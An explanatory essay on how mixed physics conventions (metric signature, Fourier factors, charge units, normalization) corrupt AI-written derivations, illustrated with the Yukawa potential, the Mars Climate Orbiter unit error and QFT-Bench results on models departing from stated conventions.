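# Requiring AI models to declare their conventions in physics derivations, and enforcing the declarations with symbolic tools

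## What a convention is, and how mixing two of them spoils a derivation

A derivation in theoretical physics is a chain of formulas that leads from the assumptions of a theory to something an experiment could measure, such as a force or a decay rate. A convention is a choice the physicist has to make that the laws of physics do not determine, such as whether time or space carries the minus sign in the geometry of spacetime, where the factors of 2π go when a calculation passes from positions to momenta, which units to use, or how large "one unit" of a field or a charge is. The choice changes the signs and numbers in the formulas, but it does not change the physical predictions as long as the physicist keeps to it throughout. If the physicist mixes conventions, by combining formulas that use different ones without converting between them, the predictions may be wrong.

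Language models (AI systems that produce text, including physics derivations) learned their formulas from books and papers that use different conventions. One remedy is to make the model write a convention declaration, an explicit statement of the conventions it will use, before it derives anything, and then to hold it to that declaration. How much this helps depends on how mixing conventions affects a calculation, and especially on whether anyone would notice.

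### Signature, Fourier, units, normalization

In relativity, time and space form a single four-dimensional spacetime, and the metric is the rule for computing the squared length of a vector in it. Time and space enter the metric with opposite signs, and the signature specifies which sign each takes. In units where the speed of light is 1, a particle with energy E and spatial momentum of magnitude k has squared four-momentum p² = E² − k² with the signature (+,−,−,−), or "mostly minus", and p² = −E² + k² with (−,+,+,+), or "mostly plus". A free particle of mass m satisfies E² = k² + m², so p² equals m² in the first convention and −m² in the second.

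Changing the metric signature flips some signs but not others. *Aspects of astrophysical particle production and beyond the Standard Model phenomenology* (2019) lists the quantities that typically stay the same (a momentum with its index up, a derivative with its index down) and those that flip (a momentum with its index down, a derivative with its index up), and warns that switching "can lead to confusion". According to *Two-component spinor techniques and Feynman rules for quantum field theory and supersymmetry* (2008), the dot product of two vectors may or may not change sign. The product of a momentum with the electromagnetic potential, for example, does change sign.

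A Fourier transform rewrites a function of position as a sum of waves, each with its own momentum, and the inverse transform recovers the original function. The Fourier convention fixes the sign in the exponent of the waves and the placement of the factors of 2π. In three dimensions, the transform and its inverse must together include a factor of 1/(2π)³, unless the 2π is placed in the exponent, in which case no prefactor is needed. *Quantum Field Theory and the Electroweak Standard Model* (2018) puts the whole factor under the momentum integral, as is usual in particle physics. Other authors split it evenly, with (2π)^(−3/2) in each transform, and the textbook *Fields* has factors of 2π under an integral over position.

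Units are the most familiar kind of convention. Particle theorists usually set Planck's constant ħ and the speed of light to 1, so that masses, energies and inverse lengths share one unit. They must still choose a unit system for electric charge. The force between two charges e at distance r is e²/(4πr²) in Heaviside-Lorentz units and e²/r² in Gaussian units, so the same physical charge has a different numerical value in each system.

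Finally, normalization is the constant factor in the definition of a field, a state, a charge or a generator (a matrix that represents a symmetry). The factor can be −1. Hypercharge, one of the charges in the Standard Model of particle physics, is an example. *A resource for signs and Feynman diagrams of the Standard Model* (Romão and Silva, 2012) adds the hypercharge itself to another quantum number to get the electric charge, while some of the works it surveys add half the hypercharge. The hypercharges in those works are therefore twice as large, though the electric charges are the same.

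### Two static sources and a scalar particle

Two heavy particles at rest can act on each other by exchanging a third particle, an idea Hideki Yukawa used in 1935 to explain the nuclear force. Suppose the third particle is a scalar (a particle without spin) of mass m. Working out whether the heavy particles attract or repel each other is about the shortest calculation in quantum field theory whose result a non-physicist can picture.

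The calculation uses Feynman diagrams, which assign a factor to each part of a process. Each heavy source contributes −ig, where g is the strength of its coupling to the scalar, normalized so that the static vertex factor is g apart from the customary −i. The exchanged particle contributes its propagator, which is i/(p² − m²) in the mostly-minus signature and −i/(p² + m²) in the mostly-plus one. The two expressions are equal, since both become i/(E² − k² − m²) when written in terms of E and k.

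Sources that sit still exchange momentum but no energy, so E = 0, and p² is −k² or +k² depending on the signature. Either way the propagator becomes −i/(k² + m²). The two vertex factors multiply to (−ig)² = −g², which makes the whole diagram ig²/(k² + m²). Matching this to ordinary quantum-mechanical scattering gives the potential as a function of momentum, −g²/(k² + m²). A Fourier transform then gives it as a function of distance:

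V(r) = −g² e^(−mr)/(4πr)

The potential is negative and rises towards zero with distance, so the sources attract. The attraction fades over a distance of about 1/m. *Neutrino-Pair Exchange Long-Range Force Between Aggregate Matter* (2016) derives this result from the mostly-minus propagator, and *Density Functional Equation of State* (2021) writes out the last integral. *Quantum Field Theory and the Electroweak Standard Model* starts instead from the energy of the vacuum in the presence of two sources and reaches the same expression.

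Suppose a model takes i/(p² − m²) from one textbook and, a line later, substitutes p² = +k², which is correct in another. An examiner would accept either expression as correct on its own.

| | (+,−,−,−) | (−,+,+,+) | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propagator | i/(p² − m²) | −i/(p² + m²) | i/(p² − m²) |
| p² for a static exchange | −k² | +k² | +k² |
| Propagator in terms of k | −i/(k² + m²) | −i/(k² + m²) | i/(k² − m²) |
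| Potential, m = 0 | −g²/(4πr) | −g²/(4πr) | +g²/(4πr) |
| Potential, m above 0 | −g² e^(−mr)/(4πr) | −g² e^(−mr)/(4πr) | +g² cos(mr)/(4πr) |

For a massless scalar, the error turns attraction into repulsion but leaves the strength of the force correct at every distance. The wrong answer looks familiar because it has exactly the form of the electric repulsion between two equal charges.

With a mass, a careful reader has a chance. The flipped sign in the denominator moves the poles of the integral (the values of k where the denominator vanishes) from the imaginary axis to the real one, and poles on the real axis give oscillation where imaginary ones give decay. At a distance of 10/m the correct exponential has shrunk to about 1/22,000; the cosine there is −0.84. The cosine also takes for granted that the calculation treats the real poles symmetrically. If the model keeps the small imaginary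 term iε that belongs in the denominator, it gets a complex potential, g² e^(−imr)/(4πr), and a complex potential between two stable particles ought to make anyone stop. (In a long derivation the exchange may sit inside a bigger integral, and then nobody ever looks at this potential by itself.)

A half-finished conversion is more misleading than the clean mix. If someone takes the denominator p² + m² and the matching p² = +k² from the mostly-plus books but keeps the numerator i out of habit, the result is +g² e^(−mr)/(4πr). This potential decays properly but has the wrong sign, so it repels for every mass. The numerator is easy to get wrong because it also varies between books for reasons other than the metric signature. *Quantum field theory and the Standard Model* (2010) has i/(k² − m² + iε) and notes that the overall i is a convention. In *Quantum Field Theory and the Electroweak Standard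 Model* the numerator is −1, and in *Fields* the propagator is −i divided by ½(p² + m²).

The usual test of a scattering calculation can also miss these mistakes. A scattering probability depends on the square of the amplitude, and squaring removes an overall sign, so the sign error in the massless case doesn't affect the cross-section when scalar exchange is the only diagram. It can affect the result when there is a second diagram. If two like charges exchange both photons and massless scalars, with equal couplings in Heaviside-Lorentz units, the attraction and repulsion cancel at rest, but the mixed calculation gives double the repulsion. Romão and Silva note that individual Standard Model diagrams usually have different signs in different conventions, which is harmless as long as the full calculation stays within one convention.

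### Errors of a factor

Mixing Fourier conventions changes the size of the potential but not its sign. Suppose the model computes −g²/(k² + m²) with the convention that puts the whole 1/(2π)³ in the inverse transform, then inverts with the evenly split convention, which supplies only (2π)^(−3/2). The potential comes out too large by a factor of (2π)^(3/2), about 15.7. The coefficient of g² e^(−mr)/r should be 0.080 in size, but the model gives 1.25, and neither value looks absurd.

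When the convention puts 2π in the exponent, the correct denominator is 4π²k² + m², because k counts cycles rather than radians. A model that leaves out the 4π² gets a force with a prefactor 39.5 times too large and a range too short by a factor of 2π. The sign of the exponent doesn't affect this example, since the potential depends only on the magnitude of the momentum. It would matter if the derivation involved a derivative or a direction of travel.

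The other standard factor, 4π, comes from the units of electric charge. Experiments fix the fine-structure constant, a unitless measure of the strength of electromagnetism, at about 1/137. With ħ = c = 1, this constant equals e²/4π in Heaviside-Lorentz units, so the charge e is about 0.303. In Gaussian units it equals e², so e is about 0.085. Using the Heaviside-Lorentz value in a Gaussian formula makes the force too strong by a factor of 4π, about 12.6, and the reverse mistake makes it too weak by the same factor. The error compounds with each power of e², so a rate proportional to e⁴ is off by a factor of about 158.

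The same factor of 4π separates correct published results for the scalar force. *Quadratic gravity potentials in de Sitter spacetime from Feynman diagrams* (2022) puts a 4π into the propagator and gets −g² e^(−Mr)/r, where M is the scalar's mass, while the papers above divide by 4πr. Its g is defined differently and is smaller by a factor of about 3.5 for the same physical force. *A Somewhat Random Walk Through Nuclear and Particle Physics* (2020) does indicate its convention, by describing its g² as the analogue of e²/4π. A model that takes the formula from a paper with one convention and the value of g from a paper with the other is wrong by a factor of 4π, or about 12.6, even though both papers are correct.

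*Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists dimensional analysis among the checks that models must learn to apply to their own output. Dimensional analysis tests whether terms added together have the same units. It cannot detect a wrong factor of −1, (2π)^(3/2) or 4π, because these numbers have no units. In the scalar example, g is a pure number, so every potential in the table has the units of 1/r, which are units of energy when ħ = c = 1. The product mr is also a pure number, so dimensional analysis accepts either a cosine or an exponential of mr.

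The check does catch some normalization errors. In the normalization usual in relativistic calculations, each heavy source contributes a factor of twice its mass to the amplitude, and forgetting to divide these factors out gives a potential with the wrong units. The check would also catch a Gaussian charge in an SI formula, because the SI unit of charge, the coulomb, has its own dimension. It can't catch that charge error once ħ and c are set to 1 and charge is dimensionless.

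### Why a model meets both versions

Nobody in physics enforces a standard convention, and there are good data on the result for the metric signature. In *Dilemmas and trade-offs in the diffusion of conventions*, Gautheron (2025) classified 22,500 papers from a high-energy physics database by searching their source files for the four signs written out, phrases such as "mostly minus" or "west coast", and the sign in front of m² in the wave equation. The estimated chance that an author uses mostly plus was 0.14 in particle phenomenology, 0.24 in astrophysics, 0.39 in high-energy theory and 0.54 in gravitation and cosmology. Two papers by different high-energy theorists, each chosen at random, will therefore have opposite signatures nearly half the time (2 × 0.39 × 0.61, or 0.48).

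Individual physicists are more consistent than their field, and most use one signature in nearly everything they write alone. Co-authors' preferences agree more often than chance would predict, but far from always. On a scale where 1 means full agreement, Gautheron measured 0.32, against 0.10 for random choice. In the 214 papers where he knew every co-author's preference and those preferences clashed, the last author, usually a senior one, tended to prevail. An instruction like "write it the way this physicist does" is therefore unsafe, because the same physicist's name can appear on papers that use either signature. The search could only count papers whose text reveals their signature, so a paper that never states its signature gives a reader less evidence of its convention than these figures suggest.

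*TASI 2011 lectures notes* (2012) and an earlier review are each available in two versions that differ only in their metric sign convention. The lecturer prefers mostly plus but was outvoted 2-1 by two co-authors on the review, and then helped devise a macro that flips the sign throughout. Having both versions helps human readers, but a model trained on both gets the same sentences with formulas that differ in sign.

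Works that share a metric signature can still differ in other conventions. Romão and Silva tabulated close to 40 books and reviews of the Standard Model, admitting only those with the mostly-minus metric, a common form of the propagator and no internal contradictions. The works still fell into ten combinations of signs and hypercharge normalization. Six of them gave the complete set of Feynman rules, and Romão and Silva disagreed with at least one sign in three of those six. One book had a vertex wrong on one page and right on another. They also describe a habit that makes these differences a problem. An article on new physics shows a few of its Feynman rules, or none, so the reader has to find the rest in a book whose convention may differ.

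A language model is like that reader, but it has read far more text. A textbook states its conventions once, in the front matter or an appendix, and uses them for hundreds of pages, so most passages that contain a formula don't include the convention it depends on. A model therefore probably doesn't reliably connect a formula with its convention.

Lu and colleagues give an example from superconductivity. The Bogoliubov-de Gennes Hamiltonian describes the excitations of a superconductor with a matrix that acts on particles and holes (missing particles) together. Authors often put a factor of 1/2 in front. The factor is needed when the list of particles and holes counts every electron twice, but not when it counts each electron once, which is possible in the simplest superconductors. Dropping the 1/2 while keeping the doubled list makes every excitation energy twice as large as it should be.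 Lu and colleagues write that models "might" add or omit the factor inconsistently unless the prompt is careful, and that this would affect every later step. They offer this as an illustration and don't measure how often it happens, and they date their examples to late 2024 and early 2025, several generations of models ago. Both conventions remain in the literature, however, so it is still possible to mix them.

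### What a declaration contains

Physicists have long declared their conventions to one another. *Spinorial quasilocal mass for spacetimes with negative cosmological constant* (2025) has an appendix that compares its conventions with those in a standard pair of monographs by Penrose and Rindler. The paper uses a mostly plus metric signature where the monographs use mostly minus, and its spinor indices run over 1 and 2 instead of 0 and 1. The conversion between vectors and spinors (the objects that describe particles with spin 1/2) also differs by a factor of √2. The appendix then traces the √2 into two later formulas. This last step is worth copying, because a bare list of convention names leaves readers to work out the consequences themselves, which is where people make mistakes.

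For the force between static sources, a sufficient declaration would be short:

- metric (+,−,−,−), so that a free particle has p² = m² and a static exchange has p² = −k²;
- waves e^(ip·x), with 1/(2π)³ under the momentum integral and nothing under the position integral;
- ħ = c = 1 and Heaviside-Lorentz charge, so that the fine-structure constant is e²/4π;
- a coupling g for which each static source contributes −ig.

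Models should declare their conventions so that supervisors can check their work more easily. Lu and colleagues point out that supervisors have limited time, and that an agent that hands over piles of derivations reduces them to mechanical checking. Without a declaration, even mechanical checking lacks a fixed reference. A supervisor who finds −i/(p² + m²) on page 12 cannot tell whether it is right, because that depends on the conventions used on page 3. Checking consistency then means, in principle, comparing every formula with every other one, which takes 780 comparisons for a derivation with 40 formulas. With a declaration, each formula is compared with the same short list, so there are only 40 comparisons, and a supervisor can sample a few or give them to a program. These checks don't show that the physics is right, but they make one class of error visible to someone who could not have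 done the derivation, which seems worth adding four lines of text.

### Where an error can still enter

A declaration is a statement about steps that the model has yet to take. Errors can get past it in five places.

1. The declaration itself may be incomplete or may contradict itself. One that fixes the signature and forgets the unit of charge leaves the factor of 12.6 open. One that announces (+,−,−,−) together with the propagator −i/(p² + m²) is worse, since a derivation can then obey it line by line and end in the wrong place.

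2. A step may depart from what the model declared. The substitution p² = +k² under a mostly-minus declaration is such a departure: the model states one convention and, some lines on, writes the formula it has seen most often.

3. The model may import a formula without converting it. The formula is correct where it came from, which makes this harder to spot than a slip of algebra. *Spontaneous growth of spinor fields in gravity* (2018) is an example of the work that a proper import takes. Its authors adopted a framework from a paper with the opposite signature, multiplied the matrices of the Dirac equation (the wave equation for electrons and their kin) by i, which removed an explicit i from the equation, and tracked the factors of −1 that appeared in other formulas. They call those factors relatively easy to track, and for people who know that they are converting, that is probably true.

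4. A tool may run with a different setting. Computer algebra packages store some of these conventions as settings with default values, and a program that assumes mostly plus will return a flawless answer to a question the model posed in mostly minus.

5. The final answer may appear in another convention than the derivation. A model can carry a Heaviside-Lorentz calculation through without a fault and then, in the last line, insert e = 0.085 because the question came with that number, or quote a coupling g to a reader whose g includes the 4π.

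## Mars Climate Orbiter, 1999: a required unit that one program did not use

The best documented case of a departure from a declared convention comes from Mars Climate Orbiter, a NASA weather satellite launched on December 11, 1998. Lockheed Martin Astronautics in Denver built the spacecraft and ran its systems in flight, while the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in Pasadena navigated it. On September 23, 1999, four minutes into the engine burn that should have put it into orbit around Mars, the spacecraft passed behind the planet, and nobody heard from it again. A written specification required both organizations to use a particular unit for one quantity in one file. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traced the loss to a program that used a different unit.

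### From a thruster pulse to a number in a file

The orbiter controlled its orientation with reaction wheels, which are flywheels inside the spacecraft. Sunlight pressing on the solar array kept twisting the craft, and the wheels absorbed the twist by spinning faster. Before they reached their limit, the orbiter slowed them down and fired small thrusters to balance the change. NASA calls this an angular momentum desaturation. The thrusters also pushed the craft slightly off its course, so the navigators needed to know how hard each firing had pushed. The number reached them in four steps:

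1. The spacecraft radioed data about the firing to Earth.
2. A ground program named SM_FORCES (for "small forces") worked out the impulse, which is the force of a thruster multiplied by the time it acts. Dividing the impulse by the craft's mass gives the change in velocity.
3. The program wrote the impulse to a file.
4. JPL's navigation software read the file and added the velocity change to its model of the trajectory.

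The Software Interface Specification, a document that fixed the format and units of this file, required newton-seconds, but SM_FORCES wrote pound-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so a firing that delivered 10 newton-seconds went into the file as 2.25. The navigation software treated this as 2.25 newton-seconds and left more than three quarters of the push out of the trajectory. The orbiter's own computer did the same calculation correctly in metric units.

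The file probably gave no hint of the unit. *Angular Momentum Desaturation File* (Ekelund, 1996) specifies the file of the same name for Mars Global Surveyor, an earlier orbiter that JPL also navigated. The document contains the words "Newton seconds", but a line of its sample file gives the impulse of one pulse only as a number, 0.44000. In pound-seconds the same pulse would be 0.09892, which would also fit the columns. The specification's section on failure protection and detection contains only the word "None". Dimensional analysis wouldn't have distinguished the units, since both are a force multiplied by a time.

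In a 2001 conference paper, quoted on Wikipedia's *Talk:Mars Climate Orbiter*, Euler, Jolly and Curtis described how the conversion was probably lost. The thruster manufacturer supplied its equations in English units. The new project started from the Mars Global Surveyor software, whose programmers had correctly included the conversion factor of 4.45. But the new orbiter had thrusters of a different size, so the equation had to change, and the factor was "buried" in it and hard to recognize. The quotation is second-hand, though it fits the board's findings. The mistake it describes is much like importing a formula from a paper without converting it.

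The specification stated what Lockheed Martin's engineers had to deliver. Noel Hinners, a vice president at the company, said they forgot to check it. "To be very blunt, it was overlooked," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *String of Missteps Doomed Orbiter; JPL Found at Fault*.

### How the error grew to 170 kilometers

One firing would hardly have mattered. The orbiter had a mass of 629 kilograms at launch, so leaving out one newton-second of impulse makes the modeled velocity wrong by 1.6 millimeters per second. After 100 days, however, the craft is nearly 14 kilometers from where the model has it, and a dozen such errors in the same direction add up to about 165 kilometers. (This is only meant to give the scale. It ignores gravity, and it ignores the corrections that navigators make from tracking data.)

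The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. The orbiter's solar array was asymmetrical, unlike the symmetrical pair on Mars Global Surveyor, so sunlight twisted the craft much more and its reaction wheels reached their momentum limit sooner. Engineers had planned to cancel the effect by flipping the craft 180 degrees every day. They later dropped this "barbecue" mode as unnecessary, but the navigators never heard about the decision or what it meant for the trajectory.

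The error was systematic because the wrong unit made every modeled push too small. Random errors would partly have cancelled. The pushes were mostly perpendicular to the flight path, and together they brought the craft closer to Mars than the navigators estimated.

| Altitude of the first closest approach to Mars | Kilometers |
|---|---|
| Planned, with the last course correction (September 15) | 226 |
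| Estimated during the following week | 150–170 |
| Estimated about an hour before the burn | as low as 110 |
| Lowest altitude considered survivable | 80 |
| Reconstructed after the loss, with the unit corrected | 57 |

The estimates fell towards the end because the gravity of Mars was starting to bend the craft's path. The bending gave the navigators strong evidence of its position that didn't depend on the thruster file, but it came too late. Even their last estimate was 30 kilometers above the survivable limit. The radio signal disappeared 49 seconds earlier than predicted. The orbiter either broke up in the atmosphere or passed through it and went into orbit around the Sun.

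### What the navigators noticed

For the first four months of the flight, the navigators couldn't use the thruster files because of format errors and incorrect data about the craft's orientation. Lockheed Martin e-mailed them when a desaturation was taking place, and they estimated its effect from the timing. They began using the corrected files in April 1999. Within a week it was apparent that the files understated the effect of the firings.

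The files violated the specification in both their format and their unit. The format errors made the files unusable, so people spent four months fixing them. The wrong unit went uncorrected during that time because the numbers were still usable.

The cause was hard to find from tracking data. The navigators measured velocity through the Doppler shift of the radio signal, which shows motion only along the line between Earth and the spacecraft, and most of the thrust was perpendicular to that line. They could see a small discrepancy, but they couldn't directly observe the full thrust, so they couldn't tell that it was 4.45 times the number in the file.

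The navigators had another warning as the orbiter approached Mars. They calculated its path from Doppler data alone, from range data (its distance from Earth) alone, and from both together. The Doppler-only results consistently put it closer to the planet than the others did, and nobody resolved the disagreement.

NASA's board gave several reasons why these signs didn't lead to a correction. The navigators discussed the conflicts by e-mail instead of reporting them in the project's formal anomaly system, whose purpose some project members did not recognize. Only the team lead and one navigator worked on the orbiter before its arrival, while their office ran three missions at once. They had joined shortly before launch, had not helped test the ground software, and assumed that the new spacecraft was much like Mars Global Surveyor.

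The last chance to raise the orbiter to a safer altitude was an optional fifth course correction, which the flight plan allowed shortly before the burn. The team discussed a request for this correction but never performed it. According to the board, nobody had completed the necessary analysis and tests, and the command sequence already running on the spacecraft left no time to send the new commands and check the result. The correction might also have delayed the orbiter until after the arrival of Mars Polar Lander, which needed it as a radio relay.

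Accounts differ on who was to blame at this stage. The board found that the navigators had not communicated their concerns effectively. The Los Angeles Times reported that they asked for the maneuver and were turned down. James Oberg, in The Space Review, blamed managers for refusing to respond until the navigators could "prove the probe was off course". If Oberg is right, managers demanded proof from people whose measurements could barely show the error. In all three accounts, the spacecraft flew for five months with a known discrepancy that nobody had explained.

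### Checks that could have found the wrong unit

The simplest check was to compare the program's output with the specification. The board found that the developers had not properly used the specification when writing or testing the ground software. An engineer could not tell the unit from the number alone and would have had to ask what unit the program's thruster equation produced.

An end-to-end test would have caught the error without anyone reading the code. Testers could have run a firing with a known effect through SM_FORCES and then the navigation software, and compared the computed velocity change with the known one. The computed change would have been too small by a factor of 4.45. Testing each program separately might not have found this, because each could do correct arithmetic in its own unit. The board saw no sign that anyone had done the end-to-end test.

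The orbiter also routinely calculated its own velocity changes, in the correct unit, and transmitted them to Earth. The project didn't use these figures, and the navigators learned of them only long after launch. According to the board, an early comparison of the figures with the tracking data might have uncovered the problem.

A fourth check, which the board doesn't mention, would have compared the force implied by the file with the thruster's rated force. Ekelund's format includes the impulse and duration of each pulse, and dividing the impulse by the duration gives the force. For the first thruster in the sample, 0.44 newton-seconds divided by 0.1 seconds gives 4.4 newtons. With the impulse in pound-seconds, the same division gives 0.99. A program that held the rated force could have detected the mismatch on the first day, assuming that the new orbiter's file had the same fields.

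The navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the velocity changes on September 27, four days after the loss, which led to the discovery of the factor of 4.45 two days later. In JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, the laboratory's director, Edward Stone, attributed the error's consequences to "our inability to recognize and correct this simple error."

### The board's findings

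NASA defined a root cause as the first action, or failure to act, in the chain of events that the project could have controlled systematically. By this definition the board found one root cause, the failure to use metric units in the ground software. It also listed eight contributing causes:

- nobody detected that the model had the spacecraft's velocity changes wrong;
- the navigators were unfamiliar with the spacecraft;
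- the team did not perform the fifth course correction;
- systems engineering did not handle the move from development to operations adequately;
- communication between the parts of the project was inadequate;
- the navigation team had too few people;
- training was inadequate, including training in why the interface specification mattered;
- verification and validation did not adequately cover the ground software.

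Most of these concern the failure to catch the mistake rather than the mistake itself. The board accepted that mistakes happen on every spacecraft project and expected the project's processes to catch them.

The board's recommendations were for Mars Polar Lander, which was due to land about three weeks after the report came out. The board asked the project to verify that it used units consistently throughout, and to audit the software behind all data passing between JPL and Lockheed Martin for compliance with the specification. It also asked the project to keep a matrix matching every requirement, including those in interface documents, to its verification. The project was to review all ground software, including reused packages, for correct data transfer, and have the software's users sign off on it. For navigation, the board recommended running other methods alongside the main one.

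Shortly before landing, the lander would receive a file with its position and velocity relative to Mars, but nobody had yet tested how the project would produce and use it. The board recommended an end-to-end test that sent the file to a simulated spacecraft and followed the simulation down to the surface. It also recommended a careful check of the coordinate transformations, where a wrong sign or axis would be an error of convention similar to those in physics derivations.

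NASA (2000), the board's second report, found that NASA already had good processes in most cases and that serious errors usually came from failing to follow them. It recommended more rigorous reviews of contractors' work. A separate audit by NASA's inspector general had criticized JPL for too often letting contractors police themselves. NASA also continued to specify the interface in writing. NAIF's *Small Forces File* (2015), a later specification of this kind, covers eleven missions.

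### What the written unit achieved

The requirement did not prevent the error, and it may even have made the error harder to suspect. The specification required metric units, so the navigators assumed that the file used them. Similarly, a supervisor who reads "metric (+,−,−,−)" at the top of a model's derivation could easily assume that page 12 uses that signature.

The requirement did let the investigators locate the fault. One program wrote pound-seconds and another read newton-seconds, and only the requirement showed which was wrong. The navigation software and the orbiter's computer were correct, and the output of SM_FORCES was not. Hinners accepted that his company had been responsible for delivering metric data. The specification also gave the recommended audit a standard to check against. Someone could have checked the output against it from the day the program first ran, but the specification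 could not reveal the error until someone did.

The orbiter error was simpler than those a model can make in a physics derivation. The faulty entry in the file was always the same kind of quantity in the same wrong unit, so multiplying by 4.45 corrected the figure for every firing. The conventions in a derivation are linked, and a model may break one in a single line and follow it again in the next. No constant factor will then correct the result, just as none turns the cosine in the example of the two static sources back into an exponential.

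The orbiter also had a real trajectory that tracking stations could measure, and the measurements eventually contradicted the model. A new theoretical result often has no measurement to check it against. The orbiter's loss shows that a team can write down a convention, depart from it and miss the departure for months. But we can't estimate from one famous failure how often written conventions work, because nobody investigates the files that arrive in the right unit.

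## QFT-Bench: models that leave the conventions a problem states

QFT-Bench, released in October 2026, makes it possible to estimate how often language models depart from stated conventions. It contains 75 problems in quantum field theory, ranging in difficulty between a hard graduate course and easy research, and the problem statements fix conventions that the answers depend on. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, gave the problems to 39 models, 22 proprietary and 17 open. Twelve models scored above 95%. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, got everything right, while two older Llama models from Meta scored 41.3%.

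### How the problems state their conventions

Liu and colleagues wrote some of the problems from scratch and adapted others from textbooks and lecture notes, spelling out conventions that the originals often left implicit. They then ran Anthropic's Sonnet 5 on a first version and read its responses to find the remaining ambiguities. As a result, they specified the direction of a path around a singular point in one problem and the normalization of the operators in another.

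A problem about a massive particle of spin 1 illustrates the result. It gives the metric as (−,+,+,+), defines the product p·x, and writes out the Fourier transform with e^(ip·(x−y)) and 1/(2π)⁴ under the momentum integral. With the indices left out, the propagator is then

−i/(p² + m²) × (η + pp/m²),

where η is the metric. In mostly-minus books the same propagator is −i/(p² − m²) × (η − pp/m²). Two signs change with the signature and the −i in front does not, although in the scalar propagator of the static-source example the numerator flips as well. So there is no simple rule for repairing a formula recalled from the wrong kind of book. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview derived the propagator from the action and got it right.

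Some problems need no such statement. One is to find the cross-section of electron-positron scattering in terms of the fine-structure constant and the usual energy and momentum variables. The cross-section doesn't depend on convention, and the problem doesn't mention a metric. Because the 75 problems include some like this, a rate of convention errors over all of them understates the rate on the problems where such an error was possible. Liu and colleagues don't report how many problems have answers that depend on a convention.

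### SymPy first, then a model as judge

A program extracted the final expression from each answer and used SymPy, a computer algebra package, to test whether it was equivalent to the reference answer. If SymPy found no match or couldn't decide, Anthropic's Opus 5 compared the whole solution with a reference solution and gave the verdict. This second check changed the scores a great deal.

| Model | SymPy alone | Final score |
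|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 68.0% | 100.0% |
| Opus 5.5 | 72.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.3% | 98.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 64.0% | 94.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 68.0% | 86.7% |

For Opus 5.5, SymPy recognized 54 correct answers and the judge accepted another 20. GPT-6.1 Sol made no mistakes and Kimi K2.5 made ten, yet they have the same SymPy score. The score evidently depends on how a model writes its answers as well as whether they are right.

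Liu and colleagues attribute the difficulty partly to answers that use different conventions or gauges (a gauge is a choice of description that leaves the physics unchanged). Ordinary algebra can cause trouble too. When massless particles scatter, the three standard variables satisfy s + t + u = 0, so u² equals (s + t)², but a program needs that relation to match them. Opus 5 ended one correct solution with a note of the higher-order terms it had neglected, and a strict comparison could mark the solution wrong because of that note. The same problem arises in *PhysMent* (2026), which tests models on interactive physics problems with a deliberately strict matcher. Its rules for regrading answers that the matcher wrongly failed cover 35 cases in which the formula was right but the rounding was off, and 15 in which the model named the right object in a different way.

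A program that enforced declarations by accepting only what SymPy could match to a reference would have rejected 20 of Opus 5.5's 74 correct answers, or 27%. A rejection also wouldn't show whether the answer was wrong, in another convention or just arranged differently.

The judge's instructions accept an answer only if it gives the requested quantity "under the convention fixed by the problem". Unsimplified expressions, relabeled indices and the sign of the small imaginary term iε are not errors, but using a different normalization from the stated one is, even if a physicist could quickly convert the answer. QFT-Bench therefore measures both skill at physics and how well models follow stated conventions.

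Three human experts checked 60 responses, four from each of 15 models. Opus 5's judgments of correctness matched theirs in 98% of cases. Liu and colleagues also tried GPT-5.6 as a judge, and its judgments matched in 92%. The final scores look reliable on this evidence, although Opus 5 also graded its own answers and those of related models.

### A charge rescaled to the familiar normalization

Liu and colleagues had Opus 5 sort the wrong answers into four categories. In a conceptual error, the model applies the wrong physics, and in a calculation error, it makes mistakes in carrying out the right method. Instruction-following errors include answers to a different question and answers that lack the required box around the final result. In a strong-prior error, the model follows a familiar textbook result or convention instead of what the problem states or what it derived itself. The test for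 this last category was whether the response would have been correct if the model had kept to the problem's stipulations or its own derivation.

Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, made such an error in a problem about a Noether charge. Emmy Noether proved that every continuous symmetry of a theory has a conserved quantity, called its Noether charge. Its size depends on how one normalizes the symmetry transformation, so doubling the transformation doubles the charge.

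The problem concerns an SU(2) gauge theory, a relative of electromagnetism with three interacting fields in place of one. Its Lagrangian (the expression from which the equations of motion follow) has the usual electromagnetic part and a "θ-term", which adds a product of the electric and magnetic fields, E and B. The problem fixes the transformation of the gauge field as (1/ev)Dφ, where e is the coupling, v is a constant, D is a derivative and φ is a scalar field. It also defines Q as 1/v times the integral of E·Dφ over space, and g as the same quantity with B in place of E. The model must express the Noether charge N in terms of Q and g.

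1. Differentiating the Lagrangian by the rate of change of the gauge field gives the field's conjugate momentum. With the signs that the problem prescribes for E and B, this is E + (θe²/8π²)B.
2. The Noether charge is the integral of this momentum multiplied by the transformation (1/ev)Dφ.
3. The factor 1/e multiplies both terms, so N = Q/e + θeg/8π².

Kimi K3 reached this result but then multiplied it by e, using "the conventional normalization" in which the first term is the physical electric charge, and answered Q + θe²g/8π². The judge marked the answer wrong because the problem had already fixed the normalization through the transformation.

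Both normalizations appear in print because physicists use them for different purposes. *Fields, Strings and Branes* gives the unrescaled charge as N = e/g + θgm/8π², where g is now the coupling, e the electric charge and m the magnetic charge. This is the reference answer in different notation. *Duality in Quantum Field Theory (and String Theory)* explains that N is an integer, then gives the electric charge of a magnetic monopole as q = ne + θe²g/8π², where n is an integer. Kimi K3's answer has the same coefficient, θe²/8π², as this well-known formula.

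Even the sign in the familiar formula varies between texts. *Fields, Strings and Branes* has a minus sign in front of the θ contribution to the electric charge, and so does *Magnetic Monopoles, Duality, and Supersymmetry*, which starts from the same gauge transformation as the problem. The difference presumably comes from how each text defines the θ-term or the magnetic field. A model that relied on memory could get the sign wrong as well as the factor.

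Rescaling by e is easy to overlook. If e were 0.303, its value for electromagnetism in Heaviside-Lorentz units, Kimi K3's answer would be too small by a factor of 3.3. Dimensional analysis can't detect this factor either. However, Kimi K3 wrote the correct charge and its reason for changing it a line or two above the final answer. A supervisor who read those lines would have found the departure at once, but could have missed it by checking only the boxed result, which looks plausible.

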